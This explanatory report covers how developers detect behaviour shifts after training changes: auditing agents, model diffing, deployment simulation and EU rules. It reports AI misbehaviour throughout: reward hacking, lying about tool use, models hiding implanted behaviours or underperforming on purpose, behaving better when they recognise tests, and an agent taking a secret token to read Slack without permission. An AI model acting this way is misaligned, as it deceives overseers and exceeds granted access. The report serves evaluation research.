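A small test would detect the cookery assistant's fortyfold rise in unsafe answers. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 unsafe answers per 1,000 would take more than a hundred times as many test answers, although the doubling would add 1,000 unsafe answers a day.

An imperfect judge further raises the number of answers needed. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, as in the earlier example, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 5,500 answers instead of 2,300. That judge would also flag about 16 of 800 safe answers, so someone has to read the flagged answers before the company can call the result clean.

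### False alarms and held-out confirmation

A company that checks 50 behaviours in 20 domains makes 1,000 comparisons. A judge can score each answer for many behaviours, so the company needs fewer than 1,000 sets of answers. But even if the update changed nothing, testing each comparison at the 5% level would flag about 50 by chance.

Dividing the 5% threshold by 1,000 would prevent most of these false alarms, keeping the chance of even one to at most 5%. But distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate would then require about 7,100 answers per model in every domain.

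A company can reduce the number of answers it needs by treating the first round as a search and retesting whatever it flags on new prompts. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 comparisons involve a real shift. With 80% power, the first round finds 8 of them, along with about 50 false alarms. The company then repeats only these 58 comparisons on new prompts and keeps a result if it is significant again in the same direction. About one false alarm remains. At 80% power, the second round would also miss one or two of the real shifts, but the company can reduce that loss by collecting more answers for each of the 58 comparisons.

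The second round also gives a fairer estimate of each shift's size. A comparison is more likely to pass the first round if chance exaggerated the difference, so the company should report the rates from the new prompts alone.

### One outside test set can mislead

A changed model could be tested in fewer domains if a good result in one implied good results in the others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) examined whether it does, using natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned three families of models on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others, some designed so that superficial shortcuts fail.

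Scores on different test sets tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this common cause, the researchers saved copies of each model during training and fitted a curve $f_d$ that predicts the score on outside test set $d$ from the in-domain score. For the copy saved at step $t$, they calculated how far the actual score lay from the prediction:

$$e_{d,t} = s_{d,t} - f_d(s_{\text{in},t})$$

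The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between these residuals. A positive value means that a copy that does better than expected on one set tends to do so on the other, while a negative value means that it tends to do worse than expected on the other.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how results on different outside tests were correlated. After the same fine-tuning, the partial correlation between SciTail, which is based on science exam questions, and RTE, a general inference test, was −0.93 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.61 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Plain scores could also differ widely between tests. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model got 86.0% on one outside set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

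Boglioni's team removed the part of each score that in-domain performance explains, so their results are compatible with the linear relationship Mukherjee and colleagues found between in-domain and out-of-domain rates. A developer cannot predict the remaining part from the training domain, and results on one outside test set predicted it poorly on another. The newer SmolLM model had higher partial correlations on average, so this may be improving. The experiment measured accuracy on one kind of task, so it is only indirect evidence about unsafe advice or flattery. Still, it is a good reason to test medicine, law and finance separately instead of using one to represent all three.

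### Automated auditors

All of these tests require someone to decide beforehand which behaviour to look for. An auditing agent is a language model that looks for problems by talking to the model under test. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor receives a short "seed instruction" describing what to investigate and invents a scenario, for example by playing a user with a growing delusion. It talks to the target over several turns, and can normally go back and try a different approach. The judge then scores each conversation on several dimensions and picks out the most worrying conversations for people to read.

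Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more seeds. The company has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The seeds reflect their writers' concerns, but the auditor can find situations the writers did not imagine.

The auditor adapts to each reply, so the old model and the candidate have different conversations and their scores are not directly comparable. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that what an auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives.

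*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a way to test fine-tuned models outside their training domain. An auditor received a description of an unwanted trait and the domain of the training data, then tried to bring out the trait outside that domain without asking for it directly. It held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several fine-tuned models. The researchers pooled the 50 most worrying prompts from each model and gave the whole pool to every fine-tuned model and the original. Because all the models answered the same prompts afresh, the researchers could compare behavior before and after fine-tuning. The resulting rates do not estimate what ordinary users would see, because the prompts were selected for provoking bad answers.

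*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents succeed, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit to it. An auditing agent questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses about the behaviour. When the agent could only converse with the model, one of its guesses was right about 37% of the time. The success rate was above 50% with the best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. One version of the agent could use Petri as a tool, but the agent was not Petri.

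The agent easily found behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but often missed ones that depend on context. One model praised any work shown to it by Anthropic's researchers and gave everyone else ordinary feedback, so an agent that never claims to work at Anthropic sees nothing unusual. The tool that succeeded had the model write user messages itself, and some of these introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher.

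These success rates don't show how many false alarms an agent would raise. Every target in the benchmark had an implanted behaviour, and a prompt in the *AuditBench* paper tells the agent this. There is also no penalty for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Sheshadri and colleagues do report that some tools produced false signs of misalignment, which agents then pursued.

Auditors did poorly in a 2025 contest that included harmless models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different method, reports that the auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, so they misclassified at least two of the three harmless ones.

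Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by their answers to public chat prompts, and their ranking agreed with Petri's published ranking on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This gives Petri some validation, but it may not show that Petri detects rare, serious misbehaviour. They point out that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failures, such as making up facts or complying too readily. A candidate could then get a good overall score and still have a dangerous habit in one narrow setting.

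### Comparing the models' answers

Model diffing is a search for patterns in the differences between two models. In the version that needs only the models' answers, Kempf and colleagues gave an old and a new model 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A language model described how each pair of answers differed. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions, summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model uses more tables", and tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts.

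Each hypothesis was scored on frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of held-out prompts on which the behaviour appears more strongly in one model's answer than in the other's. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis is right about which model shows the behaviour more strongly, so a meaningless hypothesis would score around 50%. Without instructions to look for harm, the method produced the hypothesis that the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The frequency was 3.4% and the accuracy 100%, meaning the fine-tuned model was the one giving such advice in all 17 cases. If each case were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 130,000 tries.

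The method also works on real revisions. It showed that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Held-out prompts help expose false alarms, but a method can still report real differences and miss the one that matters. A Gemma model had learned to assume that its user is female. The method reported, with 72% accuracy, that the model's answers were shorter, less detailed and contained more made-up facts. It missed the assumption about the user because few of the prompts were likely to bring it out. Rare changes are just as hard to find. If an update doubled mentions of goblins from 1 to 2 per 1,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain one extra mention on average.

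### Comparing probabilities and activations

A model's answer shows only the tokens it chose, but the model also gives every other token a score, called a logit, and these scores can shift without changing the answer. Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary text and subtracts the old score from the new one for each token $v$ in each context $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

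With the recommended settings, it does this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and then lists the tokens it recorded most often.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top, matching a planted belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Words for colours appeared with Spanish text, which fitted a belief about answers in Spanish.

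A list of tokens gives only clues about a model's behaviour. The token "chocolate", for example, doesn't show whether the model recommends chocolate or warns against it. Some matches are also weak evidence, because words as general as "math" or "Tech" would fit some item on almost any list of 52. On another model, the method picked out a group of tokens in capital letters that came from the headings of the training documents. Those tokens are a real trace of the training, but they don't identify a behaviour.

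Activations can carry an even clearer trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model. When steered this way, one model trained on false cake-baking advice wrote about baking even when asked for something unrelated.

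An agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances. The first agent identified more specific details for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The trace comes largely from the narrowness of the training. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average scores fell below the level that counts as identifying the aim. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Diff Mining held up better in similar mixtures, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. A product update resembles these mixtures more than the narrow datasets, so the 91% is not a realistic expectation for one.

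A developer also gains little from recovering the topic of the training, which it already knows. If the cookery company's results show only "cake", the company learns nothing about how its model answers medical questions. The results are more useful when they show something beyond the training data. For three of the six models trained on bad advice, the activation results alone were enough to reveal bad training data or strange behaviour.

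Subtracting activations also requires the two models to have the same internal layout, and a new generation's layout may differ from its predecessor's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) avoids this problem with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models together and can identify those found in only one. Researchers must still show that such a feature affects behaviour, as with the features in the emergent misalignment experiments.

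### Fine-tuning a copy further

A model may have a behaviour that does not show in its ordinary answers. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing for such a behaviour by trying to teach it to the model. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour in some situation needs only a small change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has to learn it from scratch.

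The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allows only a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters to change. A judge scores how strongly the copy then shows the behaviour on new prompts. Dividing by the score of a copy in which all the trainable parameters could change gives

$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all}}$$

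A value near 1 means the small change was enough. The fraction of parameters matters because no model learns anything when it is too small, and every model learns the behaviour when it is too large.

Kane and colleagues built pairs of 8-billion-parameter Qwen models. In one pair, one model left out safety warnings when its system prompt implied that nobody reviewed its answers, while the other always included them. Ten attacks designed to expose this behaviour produced it equally often in both models. After the team trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner. The same happened for all five behaviours they tried.

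A further test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model with a known fault. An earlier large search had found prompts that make it claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of a LoRA add-on's parameters gave $R = 0.64$ for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. These results match the earlier search, but false claims about code might also be easier to learn in general. Comparing several models on the same behaviour is a better safeguard against this problem, and a developer can compare the new model with the old one.

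The method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only test for behaviours that someone already suspects. It also doesn't reveal which situation triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it raises false alarms or misses behaviours. One behaviour, leaving tasks half finished, was hard to teach even to the model that already had it.

Further fine-tuning can also expose a hidden link between two behaviours. Hahm and colleagues used document training to create such a link between rubber-duck science and discouraging friendships. Testing the model before and after that training would have found nothing. Fine-tuning copies of the model on several harmless tasks might reveal such a link, but only if one of the tasks is close to the one that triggers it. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could choose tasks similar to the ones its customers use.

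Prompting is an easier first check. When Hahm and colleagues instructed their models to show the harmless trait, the linked harmful trait appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character, and never in models without the earlier document training. Adding a vector for the harmless trait to the activations also brought out the harmful one, in up to 90% of answers for one character. When they trained the model against a harmful trait they knew was linked, it no longer appeared after the later fine-tuning. A developer has to find the link before using this remedy, and even with prompting, checking a thousand traits would take a thousand separate tests.

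## Can a release be rehearsed on real conversations?

Instead of writing its own test prompts and guessing where a change will show up, a company could reuse conversations people have already had with its product. OpenAI cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the candidate model write the next answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this deployment simulation and test it on OpenAI's releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

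### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps everything up to each message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the judge's instructions for each category and records how often the judge flags it. These rates are the forecasts.
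5. After release, the same judge scores real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

Let $X$ be the candidate and $Y$ the model whose conversations the developer replays. For a category of fault $c$, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the rate in the regenerated answers and $r_c(X)$ is the rate in real use after release. The method uses the first as a forecast of the second. Williams and colleagues measure how far off it was with a symmetric multiplicative error:

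$$E = \max\left(\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)},\ \frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to Y)}\right)$$

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. For hateful content in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25.1 per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 39.0, so the error was 39.0/25.1, or about 1.55. A forecast of 60.6 would have been too high by the same factor.

### How good were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 across four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team removed identifying details and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 judged the answers in 20 categories. Eleven cover forbidden content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the others cover dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

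The team first tested whether a simulation could predict if a fault would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used for release decisions, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

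The gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the test could not indicate a change in either direction. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10 and the other method scores 9. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the scores are 16 and 20.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast at about 15 or 6.7. Across the 60 forecasts (20 categories in three releases), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

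That correlation is easy to overinterpret, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one release to the next. Almost any sensible forecast will therefore correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

### No clear gain over assuming nothing changes

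Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance as their main test. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of faults that actually occurred. If the judge finds $K$ faults in $N$ answers, a forecast rate of $p$ scores

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

and lower is better. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave $p = 0.66$, which is no evidence that the simulation is the better forecaster.

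Six of the categories show how this came about (rates are per 100,000 answers):

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
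| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this very well. But its errors in predicting fabricated facts and calculator hacking offset that success.

The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times. This comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in those categories, and a developer doesn't know before release which ones they will be. But a forecast of no change can never warn a developer about a change, so a developer who wants warnings may accept a method that is no more accurate on average, provided its occasional large errors don't lead to bad decisions.

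The results also call for some care because the team revised both its forecasts and the comparison figures. It registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, without having looked at the real rates. After looking, it found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. One was GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, entered as 74 instead of 267.7. The main test's $p$-value was 0.64 with the first forecasts, 0.20 with the second, and 0.66 after the corrections. The simulation beat rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.047$), but Williams and colleagues say that this result no longer counts as confirmatory. The same comparison gave $p = 0.13$ with the forecasts made before release.

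### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knows of in ChatGPT conversations from this period.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated audit found a fault that GPT-5 did not have. Replaying an old model's conversations can therefore expose new faults, and the method would have revealed this one before release. But the team ran the audit in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

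With GPT-5.4 the same fault produced the study's worst forecast for that release. The simulation pointed to a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate rose to 35.2. To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This splits the ratio of real to forecast rate into two parts:

$$\frac{r_c(5.4)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r_c(5.4)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

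In the first part, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any gap comes from the artificial setting. In the second, only the conversations differ. The two parts can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The setting was a bigger problem than the conversations, even though people use a new model differently. With a perfect setting, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the setting must account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating answers through different software from the live product. They have since fixed this, but the paper includes no ChatGPT forecasts made with the fixed version.

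Conversations do change over time, though. In the typical category, the fault rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one release to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The study used conversations from a longer period, but this variation suggests that a developer should replay its most recent ones.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, reading and changing files and services outside the conversation. A developer can't easily recreate all those files and services for a test. It also can't run an unreleased model on the live systems, because the model could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

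Williams and colleagues use a second language model to simulate the tools by writing the reply that each command would have received. This model can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool replies and read-only versions of network services. They tested the method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when that model had all of them. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

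OpenAI has since used the method on a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, an employee asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Although the total fell, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. A developer who looked only at the total would have missed this change for the worse.

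### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. If it recognises a share $q$ of the test conversations, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = q\,r_{\text{recognised}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it treats as real and 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of the prompts in one test and 5% in another, the measured rates will be 0.11% and 0.96% respectively. The first test would understate the problem, giving a rate almost nine times lower than the second.

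There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) is a talk by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding such awareness reduced it.

Williams and colleagues compared real use, simulation and ordinary tests in three ways, all with GPT-5.2:

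| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The ordinary tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Real conversations that the model mistook for tests often came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

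The first row shows only that a model can spot a test when asked to, not that it does so unprompted. The simulation was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A real candidate has to continue text that an older model wrote, and it might notice that the text isn't its own.

Later figures are less reassuring, with Astra's reasoning showing awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI points out that several models produced the original sessions, so the comparison with them is imperfect. When it excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This exclusion would miss cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

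Making an audit more realistic does not always change how the model behaves. In a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, researchers gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. With these, audits for reward hacking passed for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the models cheated about as often as before.

### A version for outside evaluators

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so only it can check the results above. To see what others could do, the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations, which users had agreed to make public. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds have at most two user messages.

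The WildChat version had an average error of 2.44 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. It correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. It also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the conversations were recorded long before that model existed.

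Sheahan and Carroll studied a slightly larger set of models and found a wide spread behind such averages. They needed a margin of about elevenfold in either direction to cover 95% of the forecasts. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to tell whether a particular fault had doubled.

The forecasts were worst for six faults linked to agentic work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these faults were about 37 times as large as for the other categories, as expected from short chats with models that had few tools.

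Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error on the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to show without seeing the model's doubts.

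WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, which no company could make with private data. The ranking that agreed closely with Petri's came from such a comparison. The two rankings may agree because Petri's score mostly reflects ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that appears in high-stakes situations too. They don't know which explanation is right.

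### What a replay can show about a narrow change

Replaying real conversations is especially useful for a narrow intervention because nobody has to guess which domain it will affect. Suppose 2% of the invented cookery company's users ask medical questions. A replay of 200,000 conversations would include about 4,000 medical ones, even if nobody at the company had thought of medicine as a risk. In those, the old model would give about 4 unsafe answers and the candidate about 160.

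A replay can only reveal faults common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is optimistic because a sample of 200,000 would contain no example of a fault that rare 37% of the time. If a sample of that size contains no examples, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 on the fault's rate. A new kind of fault must be more common to be discovered. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice anything that occurs at least ten times, which meant a rate of about 1 in 35,000 in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations they checked after release. The same calculation gives about 1 in 10,000 for a replay of 200,000.

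Shifts that depend on a cue may appear far less often than that. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to users who were bored on a fishing trip. If one conversation in a million fits that description, a developer would need to replay more than 11 million to expect one bad answer. Severe agentic failures can be just as hard to trigger by replay. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. Ordinary office coding rarely creates that situation, and none of the 54,218 replayed tasks was flagged at the highest severity level.

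The judge also has to be able to detect the fault. Replaying conversations before the GPT-4o update would have given OpenAI plenty of flattering answers to examine, but someone would still have had to tell the judge to check for flattery or rely on the audit to find it. Flattery is not among the 20 categories. The nearest is emotional reliance, which covers encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In that category, the forecast was below GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate rose 2.5-fold. The loss of accuracy in models trained for warmth would be even harder to detect, because the judge would need to know the right answers. A verbal tic is easy to detect by comparison. If answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a replay of 200,000 conversations would show about 400 instead of 200.

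Each replay also covers only one answer. If a new model tended to feed a user's delusion gradually over fifty messages, each replay would still start from a conversation in which its predecessor had not done so. In preliminary experiments, the team saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but it was measuring average rates over all conversations, most of which don't develop this way.

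Finally, the study compares whole releases, each of which combined many training changes. To isolate one change, a developer would replay the same conversations through two versions of the candidate, $X$ and $X'$, that differ only in that change, and compare $r_c(X \to Y)$ with $r_c(X' \to Y)$. This would also avoid some of the problems caused by the artificial setting. If the setting hides seven of every eight cases of calculator hacking in both versions, a doubling of the rate would still be visible, though with fewer cases to count. OpenAI's test of Astra and Sol on identical tasks makes this kind of comparison, but those two models differ in far more than one change.

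## Should these measurements be a condition of release?

Some developers already run the tests and replays described above, but they choose when to run them and what to do about a bad result. If the measurements were a condition of release, a developer could not put out an updated model until it had measured how behaviour changed outside the training domain and found the change acceptable. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

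1. The side effects of a training change are not proportional to its size.
2. Reading the training data does not reveal them.
3. Tests before release can find enough of them at a bearable cost.
4. Finding them after release costs more.

Experiments support the first two premises. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to recommend a hitman, and Hahm and colleagues produced a harmful model by training on 1,000 harmless answers. Both premises can be true even if most small changes have little effect. It is enough that a developer can't tell which changes need testing from their size or from how their data looks.

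The premise about tests is less well supported. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were no more accurate on average than assuming nothing would change. An agent that could only talk to a model found its hidden behaviour about 37% of the time. Large shifts are much easier to find. About 200 answers per model would be enough to detect the cookery assistant's rise from 1 to 40 unsafe medical answers per 1,000, provided testers think to ask about medicine.

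How much a test must find depends on how much harm a problem could do if it were discovered late. Rolling back a model prevents further harm, but it can't undo the harm to people who have already followed its advice.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a careful developer would test. Justifying a requirement takes a further reason, for example that developers would test too little without one.

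Betley and colleagues call for a mature science of alignment that can "predict when and why interventions may induce misaligned behaviour", and for frameworks that help developers anticipate such effects, but they don't propose a rule. They note that narrow fine-tuning is common in industry, for example to make a model play the attacker in a security test. A rule requiring developers to predict the effects of training would be premature because forecasts are still poor, but developers can measure a finished model without waiting for that science.

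OpenAI came closer to setting itself a rule after the GPT-4o update. It promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch and concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

### When developers test again

In May 2025 OpenAI reviewed some updates more thoroughly than others. It checked for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier of capability. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, for frontier models and risky new product features. OpenAI also did not proactively announce the April update to GPT-4o because it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

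The companies' policies on catastrophic risk had similar triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered updated models that had a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards did not address. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since revised, required a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

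These triggers suit their purpose, because a model that has become much more capable may be able to do new kinds of damage. But a model can start flattering users or giving unsafe medical advice without becoming more capable. Anthropic's six-month limit would eventually lead to a new assessment, but perhaps long after the update had reached users. Companies may also test more than their policies require. Anthropic, for example, has audited every new Claude model with Petri since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

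### The European threshold for modified models

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks. Providers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find and report serious incidents.

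The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. Under the "indicative criterion" in the European Commission's July guidelines (2025), a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Commission's FAQ still gives the one-third threshold,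 but describes it more strictly, as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

A fine-tune on 6,000 examples comes nowhere near this. As the Commission notes, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. For further training of the same model the parameters cancel out, which leaves a comparison of tokens. Suppose each example has 500 tokens and the original model had Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion:

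$$\frac{6{,}000 \times 500}{5.9 \times 10^{12}} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

The threshold would be about 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 650,000 times as much data as the fine-tune used. Even the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's thinking version, which took about 9% as long as pretraining, would probably stay well below it.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines leave open whether successive modifications count together. This hardly matters for fine-tunes of 6,000 examples. But a company that ran four rounds of training, each using 10% of the original computation, would exceed the limit only if the rounds counted together.

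The Commission chose the threshold because it expects that much additional training to change a model significantly. That is a good reason to regulate modifications above the threshold, but we can infer little from it about smaller ones, which include all fine-tunes on a few thousand examples. The threshold is meant to determine who takes on a provider's duties, not to predict behaviour, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach it at present. The underlying test is a significant change in "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", so a regulator could in principle apply it to a smaller modification.

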